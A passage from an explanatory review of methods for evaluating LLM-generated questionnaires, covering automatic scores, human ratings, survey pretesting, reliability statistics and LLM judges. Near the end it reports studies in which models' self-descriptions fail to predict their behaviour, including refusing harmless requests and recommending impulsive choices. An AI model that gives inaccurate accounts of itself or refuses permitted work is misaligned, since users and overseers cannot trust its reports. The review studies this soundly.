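|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.2 | 4.92 | 4.94 | 4.96 | 4.94 | 90% |
| BM25 | 46.9 | 1.88 | 4.52 | 4.48 | 4.52 | 8% |
| ChatGPT, topic and aims | 34.7 | 4.14 | 3.46 | 3.42 | 3.48 | 20% |
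| ChatGPT, with outline | 31.2 | 4.66 | 4.12 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 52% |
| ChatGLM, fine-tuned | 26.9 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 3.64 | 3.60 | 50% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 20.4 | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 0% |
| Vicuna, topic and aims | 8.0 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.56 | 20% |

BM25 has the highest Diversity of any machine configuration, but the annotators accepted only 8% of its questionnaires. BM25 retrieves questionnaires that people wrote, so the questions were specific and well ordered, but they were usually not about the requested topic.

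Diversity does not predict acceptance among the language models either. Vicuna's questionnaires were far more repetitive than ChatGPT's when both models were given the topic and aims, yet the annotators accepted 20% of each. When ChatGPT wrote an outline first, its acceptance rate rose from 20% to 52%, while its Diversity fell slightly.

### How strong are the correlations?

The published averages are enough to calculate rank correlations across the 13 machine configurations. The sign is reversed for the repeated-meaning score so that a positive correlation always means agreement.

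| Automatic score | Rating it should reflect | Correlation with that rating | Correlation with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with topic and aims | Relevance | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Embedding similarity to topic and aims | Relevance | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | Specificity | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Repeated meaning | Specificity | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Similarity of options to question | Option quality | −0.14 | 0.04 |
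| BLEU-4 with human questionnaire | None in particular | – | 0.65 |

With only 13 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the true value behind the 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. The points also aren't independent, since 11 of them are versions of just three models. Removing BM25 alone raises Diversity's correlation with acceptance to 0.58 and lowers its correlation with specificity to 0.62.

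The BLEU result is also uncertain because BM25 and one version of ChatGPT have the same BLEU scores, to two decimal places, for all three n-gram lengths reported. This is probably a copying error. Excluding both systems raises BLEU-4's correlation with acceptance to 0.81.

Diversity has a correlation of 0.70 with specificity, but a slightly stronger one (0.74) with the quality of the answer options, even though it is calculated from the questions alone. Weak generators probably did badly at everything and also repeated themselves more. If so, Diversity helps to identify weak generators but doesn't measure specificity in particular.

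We have little reason to expect the Diversity score to measure specificity. Lei and colleagues give "Has your hometown changed?" as an example of a vague question, because it leaves out the starting date and the kind of change. A questionnaire could contain ten such questions, all worded differently, and have a perfect Diversity score.

All of these correlations are system-level, so they don't show whether a higher score identifies the better of two questionnaires from the same model.

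### Options and question order

One flawed questionnaire in the paper has an age question with the options 41–50 and 45–60, so a 47-year-old could choose either. The question also has no option for anyone over 60. An embedding score can capture that both options are about age, but not that they overlap or that an option is missing.

This score can be badly misleading. The version of Vicuna that wrote an outline first had the options most similar to their questions, scoring 33.8 compared with 25.8 for questionnaires written by people, but the annotators rated its options 2.66 out of 5, worse than those of all but two other configurations. Lei and colleagues point out that the outlines contained only questions, which may have led the model to neglect the options.

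Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic measure of question order. BLEU can't serve as one, because it counts matching n-grams wherever they occur. Moving a questionnaire's last question to the beginning would change only the few n-grams that span two questions. BLEU-4 still has a correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings of order, presumably because better generators tended to score higher on both.

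### Two readings of the same results

Lei and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores "exhibit a strong correlation with human evaluations", although they don't capture every aspect of quality. Laraspata, Cardilli and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Capital Management through GPT-driven Questionnaire Generation*, read the same study as showing "a significant disparity between human and automatic evaluations". They say LLM-generated questionnaires scored comparably to human-written ones on automatic metrics but worse in human ratings.

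Each reading is partly right. The relevance scores support Laraspata and colleagues. Annotators rated the human-written questionnaires most relevant, but seven of the 13 machine configurations scored higher than those questionnaires on ROUGE-L, and nine scored higher on embedding similarity. One reason may be that good questions often use words that aren't in the topic. For example, "Do you feel safe at the bus stop?" is relevant to a survey about satisfaction with buses but shares few words with that topic.

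People scored 59.2 on Diversity and the best LLM scored 34.7, which doesn't fit Lei and colleagues' reading. As they suggest, the relevance and repetition scores rank the LLM configurations in roughly the same order as the corresponding human ratings. But calling the agreement "strong" overall is too generous, because the option score doesn't agree with the human ratings at all, and Diversity has only a weak and uncertain relationship with acceptance, the rating closest to overall quality.

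The human ratings have limits. Every average is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be if each of 50 cases had received one score, so the three annotators may have divided up the cases or agreed on joint scores. Acceptance rates of 50% and 52% differ by a single questionnaire.

Whether an automatic score agrees with human ratings may depend on who the raters are. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, 238 crowdworkers and 13 experts compared questions about political trust before and after an LLM had pretested them. The crowdworkers rated the pretested versions as more specific (3.00 against 2.86), while the experts rated them as less specific (2.72 against 2.98). Both differences were statistically significant, so an automatic score could not have agreed with both groups.

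### Staff surveys and thirteen customers

Laraspata and colleagues designed their own scores for staff surveys written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. They worked with Talentia Software, which makes human resources systems.

Their repetition score is the average ROUGE-L over all pairs of questions in a questionnaire, and they treat a high score as a sign of lower quality. The bus company's Set A scores 0.88 and Set B 0.04. GPT-4-Turbo looks better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, with scores of 0.18 to 0.22 against 0.27 to 0.34. But the prompt had told the models to vary their syntax to keep people engaged, so the score partly measures how well they followed that instruction, and it doesn't show whether varied syntax makes a better survey.

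The second score covers meaning and order. For each generated question, it combines similarity to the closest question in a reference questionnaire with similarity to the topic, then applies a penalty if the two questions are in different positions:

score = (α × similarity to reference question + β × similarity to topic) / (α + β + difference in position)

The published formula subtracts the difference in position, which would give misplaced questions higher scores. The reported penalties of about 18–22% suggest the difference was added instead. The generated questionnaires scored only 0.44 to 0.48, which Laraspata and colleagues take as a sign that the models have trouble ordering questions. But a survey isn't necessarily worse because it asks about drivers before fares.

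ChatGPT drafted 65 of the 79 questionnaires in the reference collection, and Talentia staff corrected those drafts. A high score could therefore mean that one GPT model had written something similar to another's edited draft.

The third score, which they call serendipity, should measure variety of topics:

serendipity = number of relevant questions / the smaller of (number of possible subtopics, number of questions)

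The models scored 0.75 to 0.84. The team first removes questions with an embedding similarity above 0.85, but the formula then counts relevant questions, not different subtopics. If Set B's two questions about ticket prices fell below that threshold, both would count, and Set B could get a perfect score without asking about routes or drivers.

In the human test, 13 of Talentia's customers saw three pairs of questionnaires, each pairing an AI-generated one with a supposedly human-written one. They had 60 seconds to study each pair before saying which was AI-generated. On average, eight of the 13 were right. Laraspata and colleagues conclude that the models are still far from imitating people, but if all 13 had guessed at random, eight or more would have been right about any one pair 29% of the time. Some of the "human-written" questionnaires may also have started as ChatGPT drafts, since they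 came from the same collection.

The test can't validate the three scores. The team chose each AI questionnaire for its result on a different score, and nobody rated the questionnaires' quality. Customers who identified the AI questionnaires often mentioned their greater variety of question types, so the variety may have seemed artificial to them rather than good.

### Test questions for schoolchildren

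*Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* shows a clearer disagreement between automatic scores and human ratings. It compares two models that generated multiple-choice questions about prefixes, suffixes and roots for children in grades 3 to 5. Gemma, a small model, was fine-tuned on 268 existing questions, while the much larger GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on them.

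Experts rated some of the questions for clear instructions, a correct answer, good wrong options and suitable difficulty of both the word and the task. GPT-4.1 then used these ratings as examples to score all the questions. The averages over six prompting methods are:

| Measure | Gemma | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (0–100) | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Sentence complexity (0–100) | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| Readability (0–100) | 76.3 | 78.4 |
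| Fluency, from perplexity (0–100) | 31.8 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 rating, based on experts' examples (0–5) | 3.90 | 3.34 |

GPT-3.5 scores higher on all four automatic measures, but Gemma's rating is much higher, and Gemma leads on the rating with every prompting method. The biggest difference is in whether the answer marked as correct was correct, where Gemma scored 0.89 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A question can be grammatical and easy to read even if its answer key is wrong.

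The scores also rank prompts differently. Gemma got its best readability and fluency scores when asked to reason step by step, which the study describes as a gain in coherence and clarity. But the same prompt also led to Gemma's lowest rating from GPT-4.1, 3.58.

The comparison between Gemma and GPT-3.5 needs some caution because GPT-4.1 isn't an expert and may not imitate one well from examples. *Savaal* (2025), a study of questions generated from long documents, found that GPT-4o's scores for 420 questions about PhD dissertations didn't match human experts' scores.

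The experts' own ratings also agree little with the automatic scores. The experts rated 13 types of question, all written without examples in the prompt. One type asks for the meaning of a suffix, as in "What is the meaning of the suffix in *expressive*?" These questions had good readability scores, 82 for Gemma and 76 for GPT-3.5, but the experts gave them 0.6 out of 5. Questions that ask children to break a word into its parts had readability scores of only 58 and 54, but the experts gave them 3.4.

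Averaged over the two models, readability scores have a rank correlation of 0.08 with the expert ratings across the 13 question types, and fluency scores have a correlation of −0.30. These figures are imprecise, and the study warns against comparing automatic scores across question types because fluency scores tend to rise with length, which makes them less meaningful for short questions. For example, the type that includes "What is the suffix in the word *governmental*?" has fluency scores of 2 and 0 out of 100, but the experts rated it 4.0 out of 5, the joint highest rating.

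### BARTScore on generated questions

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, tested BARTScore on questions rather than whole questionnaires. Three annotators rated 3,000 reading-comprehension questions about 200 passages, on seven qualities and a scale from 1 to 3. Fourteen model configurations wrote most of the questions, and the rest were human-written references. The table shows Pearson correlations between the automatic scores and some of the ratings:

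| Score | Fluency | Clarity | Conciseness | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 with a reference | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| BARTScore, reference to question | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| BARTScore, passage to question | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

These correlations are much weaker than those Yuan and colleagues reported for summaries. One reason is that the annotators gave most questions the top mark. Fluency averaged 2.97 out of 3, which left little variation for any automatic score to match.

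That can't explain the −0.51 for conciseness, which means BARTScore tended to give higher scores to questions that people found wordy. The cause is probably copying from the passage, since BARTScore also gave higher scores to summaries that copied the whole article. One question in the collection repeats two sentences about a pop single before asking which month the album came out, and the annotators gave it only 1.67 for conciseness. If the bus company used a page about its services as the input, BARTScore might give higher scores to questions that began by repeating the page.

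There is no obvious reason to expect BARTScore to do better on survey questions, which usually have no source passage. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *ErrEval* (2026), for example, compares its own method of evaluating generated questions with the passage-to-question version of BARTScore.

*From Answers to Questions* (2025) argues more broadly that scores based on word overlap can't show whether an educational question is logical, solvable or useful for teaching. The near-zero correlations for BLEU are consistent with this, at least for answerability.

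### Repetition scores on generated questions

Self-BLEU is easier to defend when researchers use it only to look for repetition. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) gives GPT-4 random categories to make the questions it writes for an experiment less alike, then uses Self-BLEU to check their variety. A high score would have suggested that many questions shared their wording.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Question Generation over Knowledge Base via External Natural Questions*, argue that Distinct-n and Self-BLEU measure duplication, not diversity. Their alternative compares the words in each pair of generated questions:

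difference = words found in only one of the questions / all different words in the two

The new score counts a pair of questions only if both are close enough in meaning to a reference question. Three students rated the output of three models for 50 inputs, and the score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the students' diversity ratings.

On the same dataset, Distinct-1 puts the three models in the same order as both the students and the new score, so the new score's agreement with the students doesn't show that it is better. Guo and colleagues also have a different aim from a questionnaire designer. They want many ways to ask the same thing, so a pair like "Do you agree that fares are unfairly high?" and "Would you say tickets cost too much?" suits their aim better than the bus company's.

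### Shared wording and people's answers

Repetition in a questionnaire matters partly because it can affect the answers. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026) tested whether BLEU could detect this, using 36 human-written statements about romantic relationships and answers from 35,278 people.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each person's answers from an underlying trait. Two statements have a high residual correlation if people's answers to them agree more than the trait would predict, which can happen when the statements are too alike. The researchers compared these residual correlations with three measures of how similar each pair of statements was. The rank correlation was −0.10 for BLEU, 0.06 for a similarity score based on word counts, and 0.50 for similarity ratings by the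 LLM Claude Sonnet 4.

Statements in such a scale can easily be more alike in wording than in meaning. For example, one is "I am nervous when partners get too close to me", while another describes frustration when a partner isn't around enough. Claude gave this pair 16 out of 30 for similar structure but only 6 out of 30 for similar meaning.

The 0.50 may make Claude's ratings look better than they are. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, but the statistical model appears to have included only one. Residual correlations would then be higher between statements about the same trait, and Claude could have recognised the shared subject without detecting any unwanted repetition. BLEU detected neither the shared subject nor unwanted repetition. The BLEU result tentatively supports Set A's repeated wording, because pairs of statements with more words in common didn't have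 higher residual correlations, at least in this questionnaire.

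## What shows that a questionnaire works?

Automatic scores describe a questionnaire's text, and ratings show what readers think of it. Survey researchers and psychologists also study what happens when people answer the questions. They want evidence that people understand the questions as intended, that the answers are consistent, and that the answers relate to what the researchers want to measure.

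Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* that people answering a question have to interpret it, recall and weigh what they know, and match their opinion to an answer option. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, when asked "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?", one passenger might think of the price of a single ticket and another of a monthly pass that an employer pays for. Both may find the question clear even though they interpret it differently.

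### Looking for faults before the survey

Researchers try to catch such problems by pretesting a questionnaire. In a cognitive interview, an interviewer asks a few people to answer a question and explain how they reached their answer. If the bus company asked passengers what they had counted as a fare, it would probably discover both meanings. Researchers can also run a pilot study, a small trial of the whole survey, or have experts look for faults, either informally or with a checklist.

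These methods give different results, and the one that finds the most faults isn't necessarily the best. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) reviews several comparisons. In one, a checklist detected more problems than informal expert review or cognitive interviews did on the same questionnaires, but the researchers warned that it might produce many false alarms. In other comparisons, checklists were less useful than the other two methods for predicting problems in real surveys.

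The checklist is the Question Appraisal System, or QAS-99. For each survey question, an evaluator makes 27 yes-or-no decisions about possible problems, such as vague wording, missing answer options, or a topic people may not want to discuss honestly. Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4 apply it to 118 draft questions master's students had written for a course. The students had already evaluated their own questions, and an expert evaluated the questions too.

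| Evaluator | Problems flagged per question | Agreement with the expert | Share of the expert's problems also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 63% | 22% |
| Students | 6.3 | 64% | 37% |
| Expert | 12.1 | – | – |

The agreement figures look better than they are. The expert flagged about 12 of the 27 possible problems in a typical question, so someone who flagged nothing would have agreed with the expert on 55% of decisions. GPT-4's agreement was only eight percentage points higher.

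GPT-4 did especially badly, compared with the students, at finding problems that could bias people's answers. It flagged 24% of those the expert had flagged, while the students flagged 51%. It was particularly likely to miss sensitive wording and questions with a socially acceptable answer, such as "Do you always pay your bus fare?" The words in that question are short and familiar, but many people who sometimes travel without a ticket will say yes. GPT-4 also often missed double-barreled questions.

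On a subset of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, flagged 62% of the bias problems that the expert had identified, compared with 21% for GPT-4 and 67% for two other experts. It also flagged more problems that the expert had not. Current models may therefore not miss problems involving social pressure as GPT-4 did, though 30 questions is a small test.

The three experts also disagreed with each other. On the same 30 questions, they flagged an average of 7.3, 10.6 and 11.3 problems per question, and each pair agreed on only 71–73% of decisions. Roberts and colleagues therefore don't treat the main expert's decisions as the truth, and some of the "missed" problems may not have been problems.

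*LLMs for survey pretesting* partly avoids this difficulty by testing models on questions with known flaws. The best set-up, a simulated version of cognitive testing, detected 75% of the flaws with few false alarms, and checking a 20-item questionnaire cost a few dollars. Simulated expert review found different kinds of flaw, so the study suggests using both. The results depended heavily on the prompt and the model.

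LLMs are less reliable for simple counting. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Olson and Buskirk in which several LLMs made systematic errors when calculating readability scores for 60 survey questions. An ordinary program would avoid those errors, but Lenzner's test of readability formulas showed that even correct scores are a poor guide to which of two wordings is easier.

### When the respondents are simulated

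LLMs can also suggest changes to a questionnaire. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, GPT-4o wrote statements about trust in the US government and then pretested them. One copy of the model interviewed 50 invented Americans, simulated by other copies, and asked follow-up questions about their answers. Another copy read the transcripts and rewrote ten of the statements.

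The researchers then asked 238 crowdworkers and 13 experts to rate original and rewritten statements from 1 to 5. The criteria included specificity and relevance, which came from Qsnail.

| Rating | Crowdworkers: original | Crowdworkers: rewritten | Experts: original | Experts: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.16 | 2.86 | 3.61 | 2.95 |
| Specificity | 2.86 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Relevance | 3.62 | 3.58 | 4.17 | 3.94 |
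| Bias (higher is worse) | 3.50 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.13 |

The two groups disagreed about specificity, but both found the rewritten statements less clear. The experts rated them worse on all four criteria, although the difference in relevance was not quite significant at the 5% level.

One change shows how a rewrite can damage a measure. The original statement about Congress dealing with today's problems began "I feel confident", and the new one began "I hold a cautious optimism". Someone who distrusts Congress would disagree with the new version, but someone who trusts it completely might too, because their optimism isn't cautious. People with opposite views could then give the same answer. The model made this change because an invented participant had seemed unsure, which is weak evidence that real people would be unsure.

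The same method did better at adapting an American climate survey for South Africa. It changed only five of 30 questions, and 118 South African participants rated the new versions slightly clearer (3.97 against 3.87) and slightly less biased (2.51 against 2.58). Neither difference was significant at the 5% level. In both tests, people judged the questions instead of explaining how they understood them, so the ratings can't replace cognitive interviews.

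### Predicting quality from a question's form

The Survey Quality Predictor (SQP) is a free tool that estimates the quality of a survey question from features such as its length and number of answer options. Unlike readability formulas, it draws on experiments with people's answers to survey questions.

In these experiments, researchers ask people about several related opinions and repeat each question in different formats, perhaps with a five-point scale and then an eleven-point one. If someone's answers shift with the format, the format is affecting them. The researchers assume that:

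answer = opinion + effect of the format + random error

They then calculate the question's reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. They also calculate its validity, which in SQP's narrow sense is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions and not from the format. Multiplying the two gives the question's quality, so a reliability of 0.8 and a validity of 0.9 give a quality of 0.72.

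Few survey designers can run such experiments for every question. Felderer and colleagues therefore trained the latest version of SQP on 6,218 items with known results, using 55 features of each item, such as word and syllable counts and whether the question mentions both sides of an issue. The model explained over 80% of the variation in both reliability and validity.

So countable features can help predict how well a question works, at least when researchers fit the predictions to survey answers. But the two most important features were the topic and the kind of concept, such as a feeling or an evaluation, and neither describes style. SQP also greatly overestimated the quality of some of the worst questions, the ones a designer most needs to find. SQP covers only questions about attitudes, and may not work as well on topics unlike those in its data.

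More fundamentally, SQP doesn't use a question's meaning. Felderer and colleagues say it is unsuitable for judging whether a question measures the right thing. If the bus company mistakenly asked about "parking fees" instead of "bus fares", SQP's prediction would probably barely change. Its check for balance wouldn't cleanly separate the two bus questionnaires either, because it counts a question as unbalanced if it names only one side. That applies to both "Do you agree that fares are unfairly high?" and "How satisfied are you with the bus fares?"

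Fuchs, Haensch and Weber (2026), in *AI for Survey Design*, used SQP to evaluate questions written by five LLMs. They combined the models with three kinds of prompt, four subject areas and 15 concepts to get 900 questions. Asking the model to reason step by step gave the best results. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the larger of two Llama models did about equally well.

The team's poster reports as its main finding that LLMs generate survey questions comparable in quality to those used in practice. That may be true of the items the team scored, but only 612 of the 900 were "valid", and someone using these models would also have to deal with the other 288. The poster doesn't define "valid", which here seems to mean that the output was usable, not that the item measured what it should. The poster also describes an SQP quality of 1 as measuring the concept perfectly, but SQP can't be used to check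 whether an item measures the intended concept.

The higher scores for step-by-step prompts are also hard to explain. The most visible difference on the poster is that about 90% of the items from those prompts had an introductory text, compared with 12% from the plainest prompt. But Felderer and colleagues found that features of the introduction were among the least important for SQP's predictions, so the higher scores probably came from something else.

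### When repetition helps

SQP scores one question at a time, whereas psychologists often measure a trait by adding up answers to several items. Each answer contains some error, and the errors tend to cancel out in the total. This works only if the items measure something in common, so psychologists check whether people's answers to them correlate. The usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, whose standardised version is:

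alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between answers to two items. With five items and an average correlation of 0.2, alpha is 1/1.8, or 0.56. If the average correlation is 0.5, alpha rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83.

Low repetition can therefore be the wrong aim. Suppose the bus company wants a single score for satisfaction with its service. Five questions on unrelated subjects would score as diverse on almost any measure, but people's answers would hardly correlate and the total would mean very little. The questions need to overlap in content, even if a program that compares meanings rates them as repetitive.

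Unfortunately, alpha can also rise because the questions overlap too much. Suppose the five questions are about fares, routes, drivers, punctuality and safety, and every pair of answers correlates at 0.2. The company replaces the questions on punctuality and safety with two rewordings of the fares question. The three fares questions now correlate with one another at 0.8, while all other pairs stay at 0.2:

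average correlation = (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.38

alpha = 5 × 0.38 / (1 + 4 × 0.38) = 0.75

| Questionnaire | Subjects covered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Five different questions | 5 | 0.56 |
| Three fares questions, plus routes and drivers | 3 | 0.75 |

Alpha has improved a lot, but the company no longer learns anything about punctuality or safety. Distinct-n might not reveal the problem, because the three fares questions could all use different words. Asking more questions also raises alpha. Twenty questions reach an alpha of 0.83 even if their average correlation is only 0.2.

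Felderer and colleagues similarly say that a questionnaire that covers its subject well can have a less tidy statistical structure and still be the better measure overall. And some questionnaires don't need a high alpha. If the company reports satisfaction with fares, routes and drivers separately, it doesn't matter whether the people who like the drivers also like the fares.

Language models may be able to estimate these correlations before anyone answers the questionnaire. According to a 2025 report by Hommel and Arslan, which Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted after review, they can accurately infer correlations between psychological items from the items' text alone. This would help identify near-duplicate items, but even an accurate estimate of alpha would still have alpha's weaknesses.

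Consistent answers show that the items have something in common, but not what it is. To find out, researchers can check whether people who score high on a new questionnaire also score high on an established one, as *From Prompt to Practice* does with unedited AI-generated scales. That study also checks how far the generated items overlap with the established ones, since a model may have seen the established items in training and partly copied them. Researchers can also compare answers with behaviour. For example, the bus company could check whether passengers who say they are satisfied are more likely to renew their passes.

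### Questionnaires for language models

Researchers also give questionnaires to LLMs to try to predict quickly how the models will behave. LLMs are useful for testing questionnaires because researchers can easily collect thousands of examples of a model's behaviour and compare them with its answers.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test items, many about traits and opinions. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, which specify the answer that would indicate the trait. This is good evidence that the items were about the right subjects, but it doesn't show that a model that claims to have a trait will act accordingly.

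In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) checked their items more strictly and then also tested behaviour. They reworded statements from established psychological questionnaires to describe the advice a model gives. An LLM then wrote 16 scenarios for each of 155 statements. In each scenario, a user faces a choice between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each of the 2,480 scenarios, and the team kept the 2,262 that all three approved.

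In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

When the researchers asked 25 LLMs to rate their own impulsiveness, all of them chose ratings in the lower half of the scale. Yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. The comparison used only scenarios on which people were divided, so that models wouldn't just be following an obvious norm. But a rating below the midpoint of a scale isn't directly comparable to a choice made more than half the time. The stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models were more impulsive.

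*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that LLMs gave stable descriptions of their own personalities, but these descriptions did not consistently predict what the models did in other tasks. One possible explanation is that personality questionnaires measure the ways people differ, and LLMs may not differ from one another in the same ways.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about things LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, on half of the answers and found five traits. All five had an alpha of at least 0.93 and appeared again in the other half.

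This questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. The 16 items on caution had an alpha of 0.94, but their correlation with how cautious people found the models was −0.14. The only sizeable correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

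Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain this. The same ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by LLM judges, so the models did differ detectably. However, the replies came from only 20 prompts, and other prompts might have brought out more of the behaviour the models described.

A language model's questionnaire answers can be consistent and still predict little. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaire answers from eight open models with the probabilities the models gave to prepared replies to everyday queries. Two versions of a questionnaire about values ranked each model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. Song, Choi and colleagues suggest that this happens because models recognise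 what an item is about and answer accordingly.

To test their explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their subjects less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after it. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that was not statistically significant. At least some of the consistency therefore seems to come from words that reveal what an item is about.

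People's answers to the same kinds of questionnaire did predict which of the prepared replies they found similar to their own thinking. The same questionnaire can therefore work for people but fail for LLMs.

An LLM's answers are sometimes linked to its behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that broad personality items predict particular actions poorly even in people. They compared broad items, such as whether a model is "cautious", with items about a specific task, such as whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. They tested 11 LLMs and calculated correlations within each model across different settings and prompts.

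When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks, close to typical results for people. Broad personality items had almost no correlation with behaviour. On the fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the team found the negative correlation it expected.

The results changed when the questions and the task were in separate conversations:

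| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Going along with others | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Overall, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive link between their answers and their behaviour when the questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations. On the second task, many models had apparently been acting in line with answers they could still see, rather than showing a lasting tendency. The questionnaire items were the same in both conditions, so no score calculated from their text could have shown when the answers would predict behaviour.

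## Are LLM judges better, and what are the simple scores still good for?

Unlike Distinct-n, Self-BLEU and readability formulas, LLM judges can in principle take account of what a question means. Researchers can also prompt a judge to assess any quality they can describe.

### Running a judge

The researcher writes a prompt containing the text, any background, and usually a rubric that describes what each score means. For a survey question, a score of 1 might mean that the wording strongly pushes people towards one answer, and 5 that it favours no answer. The judge then either rates one text or picks the better of two.

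Some researchers use the number the model writes. Others use the probability P(r) that the model gives to each possible rating r:

score = Σ r × P(r)

If a rating of 3 has a probability of 0.3, 4 has 0.6 and 5 has 0.1, the score is their weighted average, 3.8. Scoring this way can give different scores to two questions that would otherwise both get a 4.

A model may also give different ratings when asked twice, so researchers often average the results of several calls. That reduces random variation but not a constant bias. For comparisons, they show each pair in both orders to check whether the judge is just picking whichever set comes first. Rating one text at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the scores in the rubric can also affect the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates that order over repeated calls so each score appears equally often in each position.

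### Agreement with people

The most relevant comparison is in *ErrEval*, which tests many metrics on generated reading-comprehension questions. These are its Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over seven qualities for the QGEval dataset and three for SimQG:

| Method | QGEval | SimQG |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| BARTScore | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| UniEval, a model trained for evaluation | 0.25 | 0.42 |
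| LLaMA-3-8B as judge | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The judges do much better than the older scores, and the real gap is probably wider because the paper seems to have dropped the minus signs from some correlations. It lists BARTScore's correlation with conciseness on QGEval as 0.51, but Fu and colleagues reported −0.51. With the signs restored, BARTScore's QGEval average would be about −0.09.

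Even so, 0.37 is a weak correlation, and some judges were far too generous. LLaMA-3 gave the top mark for answerability to 84% of the questions that people had marked down on that criterion. On a sample of 300 questions, telling LLaMA-3 which errors people had found raised its average correlation from 0.29 to 0.50, and telling it which errors a small trained classifier had found raised it to 0.46. The gains on the full dataset were smaller, especially for GPT-4o, whose correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.35.

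Judges do better when they have a good answer to compare with. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) gave its judge an expert's answer to each question, and the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with experts' scores. *RAVEL* (2026) removed parts of a judge's prompt one at a time and found that a high-quality reference mattered more than the rubric. A new questionnaire usually has no such reference, so a judge scoring one probably won't reach a correlation of 0.80.

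Simple scores can also do well when there is a reference answer, as BLEU did in *BenGER*, the study of German legal answers. The LLM judge in that study graded answers that shared many words with the reference answer lower than the human graders did.

The choice of texts can make a judge look better than it is. In *SurGE*, Su, Xie and colleagues (2026) had experts rank sets of four literature reviews, three written by LLM systems and one by people. The judge's ranking by content had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the experts' ranking, but only 0.70 when the human-written review was left out. The Kendall correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.59, as it would if the judge and the experts had always put the human-written review first. A Kendall correlation of 0.59 means that the judge agreed with the experts on about 80% of the pairs of LLM-written reviews, which are the pairs that matter to someone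 choosing between LLMs.

The choice of raters can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of the three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so random clicking can't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups' procedures also differed, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.

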